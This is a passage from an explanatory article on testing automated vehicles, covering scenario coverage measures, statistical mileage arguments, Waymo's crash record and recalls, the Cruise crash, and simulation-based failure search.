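Longer trips may explain that small difference better than variety does. The target tended to be farther away on the coverage-based maps, and the method's largest gains were on two faults that affect overtaking, which a car does more often on long trips. In another experiment with coverage between 38% and 68%, coverage accounted for only 17% of the variation in how often runs found a fault.

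The experiment was also unlikely to distinguish the two methods. Even without planted faults, the car had an accident in about a third of runs, and Hawkins and Alexander could not tell those accidents from ones caused by a planted fault. A harmless fault would probably have appeared to cause an accident on at least one of the 170 maps. The researchers had also chosen seven faults that were easy to trigger, so that their effects would stand out from the other accidents.

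Tahir and Alexander used the more realistic CARLA simulator. Their car, which had one camera and a neural network for recognising vehicles, approached a T-junction while another vehicle came towards it on a conflicting path. The paths could conflict in 12 ways, and each of eight environmental conditions, such as fog and road friction, had six levels. The coverage-based generator favoured the values it had used least. The table shows the number of crashes in 100 runs.

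| Planted fault | Coverage-based tests | Random tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 30 |
| The car reacts only if the network is at least 95% sure it sees a vehicle | 58 | 69 |
| The car ignores vehicles away from the centre of the image | 51 | 54 |
| The car reacts only to vehicles that are extremely close | 37 | 40 |

Tahir and Alexander subtracted the 30 crashes that happened even without the faults. After that, coverage-based tests had triggered the three faults 28, 21 and 7 times, and random tests 39, 24 and 10 times. Even the largest gap, 58 crashes against 69 before the subtraction, would arise by chance about one time in ten if the methods were equally good.

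The two sets of tests were also more alike than their names suggest. The coverage-based generator balanced each condition separately, so it had only 12 + 8 × 6 = 60 values to cover. If the random generator chose every value with equal probability, 100 runs had about a 99.8% chance of including all 60. The conditions form about 20 million combinations, of which each method could try at most 100.

Tahir and Alexander also say that spreading tests evenly gives a more reliable failure rate for each kind of encounter. Random testing tried some kinds so rarely that their failure rates were erratic. But even when 100 runs are spread evenly over 12 kinds of encounter, each gets only about eight. If the car crashes in four of them, its true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from 16% to 84%.

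Proma and Alexander (2023), in *Systematic Situation Coverage versus Random Situation Coverage for Safety Testing*, suspected that those faults had been too easy to find. They repeated the experiment with milder ones. For instance, they raised the confidence required of the network from the normal 70% to 80%, instead of to 95%. They expected coverage-based testing to do better, but it still had no advantage over random testing. With one fault, the coverage-based tests produced 27 crashes, fewer than without any planted fault. The fault is unlikely to have made the car safer, so its effect was probably too small to show among the crashes that the car's other weaknesses caused.

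In all three studies, both methods used the same simulator and the same range of settings. A random test could include heavy fog only because somebody had made fog one of the settings. The experiments compare methodical and random ways of choosing from those settings, and suggest that the choice of method matters little for simple, crash-prone cars. They do not compare either method with ordinary driving or with tests that engineers write by hand, which might never include fog.

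*SCALOFT* applies situation coverage to the simulated drone in a mine. It defines situations by five yes-or-no features: whether the route turns a corner, whether there is an obstacle, whether the drone must fly near a wall, whether the mine is lit, and whether a person is present. These give 2^5 = 32 situations. The researchers planted three faults, such as a three-second delay in detecting people, and each led the drone to break a safety requirement. But they did not compare situation coverage with random testing, and they do not report a final coverage figure.

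The drone also hit a bar while flying in total darkness, apparently without a planted fault. The testers had turned off the lights because of the list, so this is a small success for the method. The researchers' fuller model of the mine also includes airflow, dust, moisture and methane, which they left out of the 32 situations to keep the number manageable.

### Functional, logical and concrete scenarios

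Scenario coverage is based on sequences of events. Mühlenstädt and Bause describe a framework that specifies scenarios at three levels of detail. A functional scenario describes events in words, such as "a lorry stops at a crossing, and a pedestrian hidden behind it starts to run". A logical scenario replaces the words with parameters and ranges, such as a pedestrian speed of 2 to 5 metres per second. A concrete scenario gives every parameter one value, so that a simulator can run it.

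The choice of level determines what testers can count. A list of functional scenarios is finite, but one test of the running pedestrian may count as covering every speed and distance. Concrete scenarios specify exactly what the car faced, but their number is unlimited, so testers can't calculate the percentage covered. At the logical level, testers can divide the ranges into bins and measure *t*-way coverage, but deciding how wide to make the bins is again difficult.

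de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database*, avoid the problem by counting scenario categories, such as "another vehicle cuts in". They are interested in scenarios that developers extract from recorded driving and later turn into tests. They ask whether the collected scenarios cover the ODD, and whether they cover everything relevant in the recordings.

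For the ODD, they attach tags to each scenario, such as "truck" or "vehicle on the left". Every pairing of a tag with a category forms a cell, and each cell should contain at least n scenarios:

tag coverage = (sum over all cells of the smaller of n and the number of scenarios in the cell) / (n × number of cells)

If n is 10, a cell with four scenarios contributes 4 out of a possible 10. A cell with 500 scenarios contributes only 10, so common events cannot make up for missing ones.

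For the recordings, they measure the share of time that the scenario categories account for:

time coverage = (moments that belong to at least one scenario) / (all recorded moments)

They also calculate the share of nearby road users who have a main part in at least one scenario, and the share who have one for the whole time they are nearby.

De Gelder and colleagues tried these measures on highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways. They treated each of about 110,000 vehicles in turn as the automated car, and used 10 scenario categories and 18 tags. Each of the 180 combinations of category and tag contained at least 10 scenarios, so tag coverage was 100% for n = 10. With n = 100, nine combinations fall short, and the published counts give a score of 96.6%. All the tags describe the surrounding vehicles, so even a score of 100% does not show whether the data cover rain, darkness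 or people on the road.

The ten categories covered only about 75% of the recorded time. During the rest, either no other vehicle was nearby or none fitted a category. Adding a category for driving with no vehicle ahead would raise time coverage to 100%.

That category may be reasonable, but a score that is so easy to raise guarantees little. As de Gelder and colleagues point out, two categories called "driving on a motorway" and "driving elsewhere" would also reach 100% without capturing anything useful. Software that wrongly detects scenarios can raise the score too. Adding narrower categories makes the list more informative but creates cells that are harder to fill, so time coverage and tag coverage tend to trade off against each other.

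The measures are most useful for finding gaps. Every vehicle in the same lane and no more than 10 metres ahead had a main part in some scenario. When the limit was extended to 15 metres, some vehicles did not. Most of these were in traffic jams, two places ahead of the automated car, and the list of scenario categories did not cover them. A developer could then decide whether to add a category for sudden braking by the second vehicle ahead.

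### Recognising scenario types automatically

A large fleet records far more driving than people can sort by hand. Mühlenstädt and Bause turn each traffic scene into a graph, in which every road user is a point and lines show who is following, beside or facing whom. Software then searches the graph for 18 smaller patterns, such as a vehicle cutting in or a row of vehicles crossing an intersection.

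The study compared 17,000 real scenes from six US cities with 2,050 scenes it generated in CARLA. The 18 patterns accounted for 62% of the road users. One pattern, in which a vehicle ahead moves out of the lane at an intersection, appeared in 8.2% of the real scenes but only 0.3% of the simulated ones. Simple following was more common in the simulated scenes (42.3%) than in the real ones (31.8%). A developer who had tested only in this simulator would know from these figures which scenes to add.

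Comparing tests with real traffic in this way is more useful than a percentage alone. However, Mühlenstädt and Bause did not test a driving system, so they did not show that filling the gaps would expose failures. The connections in their graphs also depend on lanes, which suits vehicles better than pedestrians crossing the road.

In *SCOUT*, Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues (2025) labelled 90,000 short scenes from a fleet of automated vehicles, using 68 types of conflict, such as one vehicle turning across another's path. A largely automated tool labelled 10,000 scenes. They used these to train a large model that interprets images and text, and that model labelled the other 80,000. They then trained a much smaller model to reproduce the large model's labels from data that the vehicle's software had already computed. The smaller model takes about 7 seconds per scene, compared with 69 seconds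 for the large model and 10 to 15 minutes for a person.

This makes it practical to measure coverage across a whole fleet, but labelling errors can fill cells that should be empty. On average, about 18% of the conflicts that the small model reported were not in the reference labels. If a rare type of conflict has only one labelled example, that label may be wrong and the data may contain no real examples. Yildiz and colleagues measured how accurately the model labels scenes, but did not test whether better coverage leads to finding more faults.

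### Estimating what nobody has recorded yet

None of these measures can count a type of scenario that is missing from the list. Statisticians do have a way to estimate how often such types will turn up, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing:

share of future encounters that will be of new types ≈ (types recorded exactly once) / (all recorded encounters)

Suppose a fleet has recorded 10,000 encounters, and 120 of them are of types that appear only once. Then an estimated 120/10,000, or about 1.2%, of future encounters will be of types the fleet has not recorded.

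To see why, remove one of the 10,000 encounters at random and treat it as the next one the fleet will meet. Its type is new if it does not appear among the other 9,999, which is true of exactly 120 encounters. In general, if type i makes up a share pᵢ of all encounters, the expected value of the estimate after N encounters is:

sum over all types of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^(N − 1)

Each term is the chance that an encounter is of type i multiplied by the chance that none of N − 1 other encounters is of that type. The formula does not require knowing how many types exist.

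The estimate assumes that encounters are independent and that future driving resembles past driving. Recordings from a dry summer are a poor guide to the first snowfall. Clustered encounters make the estimate too low. If the fleet passes one carnival parade and records 12 encounters with floats, floats no longer count as a type seen once, although the fleet has met only one parade.

The result also depends on how people define the types. In the highD recordings, the rarest of the ten categories contained 819 scenarios. No category appeared only once, so the estimate for new types is 0%, although a quarter of the recorded time fitted no category. If every exact set of movements counted as its own type, almost every encounter would be unique and the estimate would be close to 100%. Developers therefore need to define the types in advance and label as new anything that does not fit them.

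Hauer and colleagues (2019), in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, addressed the related problem of when to stop collecting scenarios. They treated it as a version of the coupon collector's problem, which is to work out how many packets a person must buy to get every picture in a set. If all the pictures are equally common, completing a set of 32 takes about 130 packets on average. The drone testers in the mine would need about as many flights to fill their 32 cells if they chose situations at random.

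Scenario types are not equally common, and the rarest ones determine how long the collection takes. Suppose there are k types and each makes up at least a share p of encounters. The chance of missing any particular type in N encounters is at most about e^(−pN), so the chance of missing at least one of them is at most k times that. To keep this below 5%, a fleet needs:

N ≥ ln(20k) / p

With 50 types, the rarest of which occurs once in 10,000 encounters, the fleet needs about 69,000 encounters. If the rarest occurs once in a million, it needs 6.9 million. Developers must assume values for the number of types, k, and the frequency of the rarest, p, which are hard to know while some types remain unseen. Good and Turing's estimate requires neither value, but it gives only the total share of encounters that will be of new types, not what those types are or whether they are dangerous.

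### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman who was crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car. The driverless car belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. It braked, hit her and stopped with her underneath. Then it set off again to pull over. According to California's Department of Motor Vehicles, it dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) and reached 7 mph (11 km/h).

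Exponent, an engineering firm that investigated for Cruise, found that the software had mistaken the impact for a collision with the side of the car. Pulling over can be sensible after a minor side collision, because it clears the road. The missing test was therefore one in which the car had to decide whether to move with a person underneath it. The table applies the measures from this section and the last to that case, using the lists from the examples and studies, though Cruise's own lists may have been different.

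| Measure | What tests could cover | Would it have shown the missing test? |
|---|---|---|
| Combinations of the ten conditions at a crossing | Pedestrians who stand, walk or run | No, because nobody lies under the car |
| The 60 boxes for junctions and road users | A pedestrian at every shape of junction | No, because an ordinary pedestrian ticks the box |
| Tags and scenario categories | Tagged vehicles in ten motorway scenarios | No, unless somebody had added a suitable tag or category |
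| Share of recorded time or road users | Everything in the recordings that fits a category | Only if a recording included such a crash |
| The 18 graph patterns | Vehicles following, beside or facing one another | No, because no pattern describes a person under a car |

The conflict types that Yildiz and colleagues used would not have exposed the gap either, because they left out the single-driver group, where such taxonomies usually put a car that hits a pedestrian. WM-Cov, the 2026 measure that combines single conditions with chosen pairs of them, could have exposed it only if its list had included a person under the car.

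Recordings were also unlikely to include such a collision. In its recall notice the following month, Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might happen once in 10 million to 100 million miles. Even at the higher rate, a fleet that records 5 million miles has about a 61% chance of never meeting one. If it did, the car's sensors might lose track of the person under the car. She would then be missing from the recorded data, which would not reveal the gap in road-user coverage. Cruise could have used Good and Turing's estimate to predict that its fleet would keep meeting new types of encounter, but not to identify this one.

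A small table of post-collision situations would have exposed the gap. Four positions for the person (in front of the car, beside it, behind it or underneath) and two actions for the car (staying still or pulling over) make eight cells. If nobody had tested pulling over with a person underneath, that cell would have been empty. If no test had put a person under the car at all, checking whether each position had been tested would have been enough to find the gap.

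Micro-scale situation coverage suits this case best because it counts what happens during a run, including events after the first impact. The simulation would have to continue after the crash, and someone would still have to think of "underneath". The drone researchers' method for choosing which faults to plant might prompt the idea. They applied guidewords from hazard analysis, such as "late" and "unintended", to the drone's functions one at a time. An engineer who applied "unintended" to a rule for pulling over after a collision would ask when the car might pull over even though it should stay still, and whom it could injure by moving.

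## Statistical evidence from operation

Engineers can count how often a system fails over its exposure, meaning the miles, hours or flights it has completed, instead of counting items. They don't need a list of situations, because real use includes them in their true proportions. But serious failures are rare, so the exposure has to be very large.

### How far a car must drive without a death

Suppose a car has a fatal crash with probability r in any given mile, and each mile is independent of the others. The chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − r)^n, which is very close to e^(−rn) when r is small. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below r, testers need enough miles that a car with a rate of r or worse would have had at most a 5% chance of getting through them without a death:

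e^(−rn) = 0.05, so n = ln(20) / r ≈ 3/r

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report, applied this to American roads, where 1.09 people died per 100 million miles driven in 2013. A driverless fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that its death rate was lower. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would take 12.5 years to drive that far.

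One death raises the requirement, because testers must then rule out that a car as dangerous as a human driver would have had one death or none. Their formula for imperfect cars gives these distances:

| Deaths during the test | Miles needed | Time for 100 cars |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million | 12.5 years |
| 1 | 435 million | 20 years |
| 2 | 578 million | 26 years |
| 3 | 711 million | 32 years |

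Testers should choose the distance before they start. If they plan for 275 million miles but extend the test to 435 million after one death, the car gets two chances to pass. A car no safer than a human driver would then pass about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

A good car can easily fail this test too, since one with half the human death rate has only a 22% chance of completing 275 million miles without a death. If a fleet's true death rate were 20% below the human one, the approximation that Kalra and Paddock use gives about 5 billion miles as the distance needed to show the difference, but a fleet that drove that far would have only about an even chance of showing it. Measuring a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the hundred cars.

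Injuries are much more common than deaths, at 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so the failure-free distance is only about 3.9 million miles. Kalra and Paddock treat this distance only as a theoretical minimum because it assumes that the cars injure nobody. They conclude that test-driving alone cannot provide enough evidence that driverless cars are safe, in terms of either deaths or injuries.

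### Aircraft software and the billion-hour problem

Aviation had faced the same problem two decades earlier. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system allowed at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, or one failure in 10 billion hours. Testers would wait more than a million years on average for the first failure if they ran one copy, and 114 years if they ran 10,000.

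For comparison, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles at 25 mph is one death in about 3.7 million hours. The aircraft requirement is about 2,700 times stricter, which is why a manufacturer of flight controls cannot collect the evidence, though the operator of a large fleet of cars might.

Reliability growth models predict how reliable the latest version of a program is from its whole history of failures and repairs, instead of only that version's test hours. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment, in which the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to less than 0.1% as programmers removed six bugs. If that trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the aircraft requirement. Finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years, because by then the program would hardly ever fail.

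Running tests faster than the system normally operates is practical only for systems that receive inputs infrequently. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that receives one input a day would need about 1.3 years of testing. A flight control system receives ten or more inputs a second, so testing it at that rate would take at least as long as operating it. Someone also has to decide whether each output was right, which can take longer than running the program.

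Another option is to install two separately written programs. If each failed once in 100,000 hours and the failures were independent, both would fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. Butler and Finelli object that nobody can assume independence, since programmers may make the same mistakes. They add that confirming it by experiment would take as long as testing the whole system. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* likewise concludes that scientific evidence can justify only relatively modest claims about software.

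### Giving credit for evidence from before the test

The 3/r rule leaves out what engineers knew before the first mile, but Bayesian inference can include it. An assessor starts with a probability for each possible failure rate (the prior) and updates those probabilities as the miles accumulate. But few people can justify a complete prior, and for very rare failures the answer may depend mostly on details of the prior that the assessor made up.

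Conservative Bayesian inference asks for much less. The assessor might state only a probability θ that the failure rate is no higher than some low value ε. Many priors fit that statement, and the method uses the one that leads to the most pessimistic conclusion. It puts the probability θ exactly at ε, because an even safer car would have been more likely to finish the test without a failure. It puts the remaining probability just above r, the highest acceptable rate, where the car is unacceptable but has the best chance of getting through the test undetected. After n miles without a failure, the assessor's confidence that the rate is at most r is at least:

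θe^(−εn) / (θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−rn))

For example, let r be the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and ε a tenth of it.

| Prior probability that the car is ten times as safe as a human driver | Miles without a death for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 50% | 300 million |
| 80% | 159 million |
| 90% | 76 million |
| 95% | None |

With a prior of 50%, the method requires more miles than the 3/r rule because it gives the evidence so little weight. With a prior of 95%, the assessor was already confident enough, and the driving adds nothing to the claim. The result therefore depends heavily on how θ was chosen. θ has to rest on evidence such as design analysis and earlier tests, and an assessor who sets it at 90% because the fleet has driven well so far is counting the same miles twice.

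The formula also assumes that the failure rate is constant and that no failures have occurred. After a single death, this simple version no longer works, because the most pessimistic prior would assign θ to a failure rate of zero, which the death has ruled out, and confidence would fall to zero. To continue, the assessor must also specify the lowest failure rate a real car could plausibly have.

### Waymo's crash record

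Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Alphabet, has driven far more miles than the hundred imaginary cars could. By the end of June 2026, its vehicles had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo compares its number of crashes with the number expected of human drivers over the same distance in the same areas.

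| Outcome of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

The counts are calculated from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes. The intervals are exact Poisson intervals for those counts and do not include any error in the human figures.

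Those figures come from police reports and official traffic estimates. Waymo's researchers include only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road that its taxis use, leave out freeways, and give more weight to the neighbourhoods where the taxis drive most. They also count crashed vehicles rather than crashes, because when two human drivers collide, both belong to the group being compared. Nationally, there were 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles in 2022, but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Comparing a fleet's crashed vehicles with the national crash rate therefore makes the fleet look much worse than it is.

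The improvement is uneven across types of crash. The table covers crashes with a reported injury, whoever was at fault.

| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles meeting at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
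| Secondary crash | 55 | 23 | 59% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Rear-end collisions make up about 17% of the injury crashes expected with human drivers and 48% of Waymo's. Waymo does not report a statistically significant reduction in airbag crashes that were head-on collisions (9 against an expected 13) or secondary crashes (19 against an expected 30).

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) is the newest peer-reviewed comparison on Waymo's list and covers 56.7 million miles. Waymo's 2026 figures use the same method on almost five times that distance. They are the company's own analysis, but it publishes the data for others to check.

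*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types for every company that reports driverless crashes to the US government. The comparison doesn't use mileage, so it can't show how often the cars crash, but it finds that the crash mix is consistent with Waymo's crash rates. Insurance claims offer another check. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), a study of claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injury than among human drivers generally. Compared with human drivers in recent car models, the reductions were 86% and 90%. The reinsurer Swiss Re conducted the study with Waymo, so it is only partly independent.

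### Weak points in the comparison

*Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem*, a March 2026 press report, mentions safety advocates who question how the company presents its technology to the public. Waymo's own notes on its method give more specific reasons for caution.

People don't report every crash to the police. For injury crashes, Waymo adjusts the human figure upward using a national estimate that 32% go unreported, though it acknowledges that the share may vary by city. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%, rather than 82%. The other two outcomes are not corrected for underreporting.

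The human average includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Sober, attentive drivers would be a harder standard to meet, but nobody knows how many miles they drive. Waymo's figures aren't adjusted for time of day, and they leave out crashes that a Waymo vehicle contributed to without being touched. Police data leave out the same kind of crash for human drivers, so the comparison is fair in that respect, but it would miss a driverless car that often made other drivers swerve into each other.

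None of these points seems large enough to account for an 82% reduction. There is strong evidence that Waymo's cars have had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers on these streets.

### Whether the miles say anything about deaths

Waymo has now driven almost exactly the distance that Kalra and Paddock calculated, but it does not claim a lower death rate. The company says its mileage is still too small for a statistically significant result, and it reports fatal crashes only as part of a combined category of crashes with serious injury or death.

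That distance is enough only if nobody dies, and it is only a rough guide for Waymo. The rate of 1.09 covers all American roads and all vehicles, including motorcycles, and counts people killed rather than vehicles involved. Waymo would need the rate for fatal crashes on the streets it uses.

More driving will strengthen the evidence fairly soon. Waymo said it was driving more than 4 million miles a week, in a statement quoted in CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026). At that pace, counting from June 2026, Waymo would take about ten months to reach 435 million miles, the distance required if one death has occurred. It would take about 41 years to reach the 8.8 billion miles needed to measure the human death rate to within 20%.

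Fewer serious injuries make fewer deaths plausible but don't prove them, because a machine could have an unusual fault that rarely hurts anyone but usually kills when it does. Waymo also cites a simulation of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This evidence is indirect and depends on how realistic the simulation was.

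### Changing software and new cities

These calculations all assume one system with one failure rate, but Waymo keeps updating its software. Its figures combine every version since the service began, because splitting the miles by version would leave too few for each. A version that the whole fleet used for eight weeks would cover about 32 million miles. Even if nobody died, the 3/r rule would show only that the version's death rate was below about 9.4 per 100 million miles, a limit nearly nine times the human rate.

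Developers can argue that new versions are usually better, and Waymo puts each one through a separate approval process before release. But this argument depends on the approval process, so miles driven by earlier versions are evidence of a new version's safety only if the process would catch a rare new fault.

A good safety record in one city can't simply transfer to another, because crash risk differs between cities. On the streets that Waymo uses, human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and only 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo therefore compares its record in each city with that of human drivers there, which works only after it has driven in that city for a while.

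| Area | Million miles | Serious crashes expected with human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 9 | 1 |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 32 | 2 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 10 | 0 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 4 | 0 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 2 | 0 |

Waymo lists a 100% reduction in both Atlanta and Los Angeles. A fleet no better than human drivers would have had about a 15% chance of the same perfect record in Atlanta, but less than a one in 10,000 chance in Los Angeles. The 271 million miles provide very little evidence about driving in snow, because none of the five areas has much of it.

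### The stopped school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm extended, and wait until the lights stop flashing and the arm retracts. In the autumn of 2025, some Waymo cars stopped for school buses but drove on too early. The company's explanation is in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator.

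Waymo had designed its cars to keep out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A software version dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted the behaviour of other road users. With that change, the software could classify a car waiting behind a school bus as blocking the bus, and move the car off to clear the way. Waymo says the rule about priority vehicles predated the update but caused this behaviour only after it.

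The first known case of a Waymo vehicle passing a stopped school bus was on 22 September. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) records that media reports prompted the regulator to open an investigation on 17 October. Waymo installed a correction in stages between 5 and 17 November, and in December it formally recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles. The company knew of 12 police citations and no collisions.

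The problem continued after the correction. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the Austin school district told the regulator about five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that the district had documented 23 incidents by late January 2026, and that the NTSB had begun its own investigation. Atlanta's schools had recorded nine since May 2025. If any of the Atlanta incidents happened before the August update, that update cannot have been the only cause.

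Later in 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles to examine whether the recall had worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the correction was complete. In one Austin incident, the car drove on while a student was crossing the street. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

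None of these violations appears in the crash tables, because no car hit anyone. The crash record is in effect a test oracle that accepts any drive without a collision. Cameras mounted on the buses gave the schools a better oracle for detecting these violations.

Even injuries might have been hard to see in the average. If Waymo's cars had hit and injured 20 children beside school buses, parents in Austin would reasonably have considered the overall reduction in injury crashes irrelevant. That reduction, compared with human drivers, would still have been 80% instead of 82%, with 203 injury crashes instead of 183.

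Axios reports that Waymo believes the November update made its cars better than people at stopping for school buses. That may be true, since many people pass them illegally. But human drivers make this mistake separately, while every car in a fleet runs the same software. According to the recall report, 100% of the vehicles have the defect. A fault like this can therefore recur at the same bus stops day after day, which also violates the assumption that failures are independent.

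Situation coverage could have exposed the fault, but listing "stopped school bus" as a situation to test might not have been enough. The cars slowed down or stopped at first, so a test that ended then would have passed. To expose the fault, the simulation would have had to continue until the bus retracted its stop arm, and Waymo would have had to repeat it after changing a part of the software that had no obvious connection with school buses.

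Two more recalls in 2026 concerned particular situations. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes cars that might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads. NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026) covers 3,871 vehicles. Waymo's crash comparison leaves out freeways, so it could not have revealed the construction-zone problem however many miles it included.

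Exposure can still help in such cases if developers count encounters instead of miles. To show with 95% confidence that its cars illegally pass fewer than one stopped school bus in 10,000, Waymo would need about 30,000 encounters without a violation. Its chief safety officer, whom Blad quotes, said that the cars meet school buses thousands of times a week. If 3,000 of those weekly encounters were with buses stopped with their lights flashing, ten weeks would be enough. Waymo would have to check every encounter for violations, restart the count after any relevant change to the software, and know beforehand that school buses were worth counting.

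## Searching simulations for failures

Rare failures take a long time to appear in real driving, but in a simulator testers can guide each run towards one. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) divides this work into three tasks: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating how often failures happen. In all three, testers choose what happens around the car and observe how it responds, without examining its code or the weights of its neural networks.

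### Falsification

Falsification is the search for any run that breaks a safety requirement. At the crossing without signals, a computer could choose when a pedestrian steps out from behind a lorry and how fast the pedestrian walks. Call these choices x. The simulator plays out the run and returns a safety margin c(x), such as the smallest distance between the car and the pedestrian. The task is then:

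choose x to minimise c(x), and stop when c(x) < ε

Here ε is the smallest acceptable margin, perhaps half a metre. A margin is more useful than a pass or fail because it shows whether the search is getting closer to a failure. Suppose the car comes within 4 metres of a pedestrian who steps out after 3 seconds, and within 2 metres of one who steps out after 3.5 seconds. The car passes both tests, but the smaller margin in the second is a reason to try 4 seconds next.

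Some requirements have several parts. Corso and colleagues give the example of two aircraft that must never be within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time. The margin at any moment is the larger of two numbers, the horizontal distance minus 500 and the vertical distance minus 100. Aircraft 600 feet apart horizontally and 80 feet vertically have a margin of 100, because they are still far enough apart horizontally. The margin for the whole flight is the lowest margin at any moment.

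A search can get stuck if the margin falls to 2 metres and then rises whichever way the computer changes x, even though a very different x would cause a crash. Long runs also allow an enormous number of choices. A pedestrian who can speed up, slow down or carry on at each of 100 time steps has 3^100 possible walks, a 48-digit number. A successful search may also keep finding the same crash. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) criticises falsification methods for tending to settle on one failure without exploring others.

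### Adaptive stress testing

A falsifier may return a crash that would almost never happen, such as one with a pedestrian who sprints, stops and turns back. Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure instead:

choose x to maximise p(x), provided that x leads to a failure

Here p(x) is the likelihood of x in a model of the surroundings. Lee (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, describes its use on a prototype system for preventing collisions between aircraft. Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, adapted it to a simulated car approaching a pedestrian crossing. A learning program controlled the pedestrians' acceleration and the errors in the car's sensors, and received these rewards:

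- 0 if the car hit a pedestrian
- −10,000 − 1,000 × the remaining distance, if the run ended without a crash
- −log(1 + M) at every other step

M measures roughly how many standard deviations the program's choices are from the model's expected values. The program therefore has to cause a crash while making the pedestrians and sensors behave as normally as possible.

This reward doesn't quite match the goal. The penalty is log 4, or about 1.4, for one step with M = 3, and about 2.1 in total for three steps with M = 1, so the reward favors the single large deviation. But Koren and colleagues' model of pedestrians uses normal distributions, under which the three small deviations are about 20 times as likely. The program can therefore miss the most likely crash even if it learns to maximize the reward perfectly.

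They compared two learning methods, a tree search and a neural network, by the number of simulation steps each needed.

| Pedestrians at the start | Tree search | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| One, near the road | 491 million | 0.8 million |
| One, two metres farther back | 1.85 million | 0.8 million |
| Two, on opposite sides | 1.61 billion | 1 million |

Koren and colleagues say the neural network needed less than 1% as many steps as the tree search, but in the second case it needed 43% as many. They had also multiplied the tree search's average by 100 to allow for the repeated runs needed to trust its result. Without that factor, the tree search found a crash in the second case after about 18,500 steps, far fewer than the neural network needed. However, the network's crashes scored better on the reward in all three cases.

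Only the second case exposed a fault in the car, which ignored pedestrians until they were in the road. In the other two, Koren and colleagues blame the pedestrian, who turned towards the car. They suggest limiting the search to crashes for which the car is responsible, which would require a formal definition of responsibility.

Lee also describes a version that searches for cases where one system fails and another does not. Developers could use it to compare software before and after an update. In principle, this search might have caught Waymo's school bus problem, but only if the simulator included school buses and the test oracle checked for violations of the law on passing them.

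### Making rare crashes common

Neither method shows how often the car will fail. The plain way to find out is to run N simulations in which everything occurs as often as in real traffic, and count the failures. If the true failure rate is p, the standard error as a share of p is:

relative standard error = √((1 − p) / (pN))

To estimate a failure rate of one in a million with a relative standard error of 10%, testers need about 100 million simulation runs, which would contain about 100 failures. At ten seconds per run, that would take one computer about 32 years.

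Importance sampling makes dangerous events more common and then corrects for having done so. Testers draw their runs from an altered distribution q instead of the real one, p, and give each failure a weight:

estimated failure rate = (1/N) × the sum of p(x) / q(x) over all runs that end in failure

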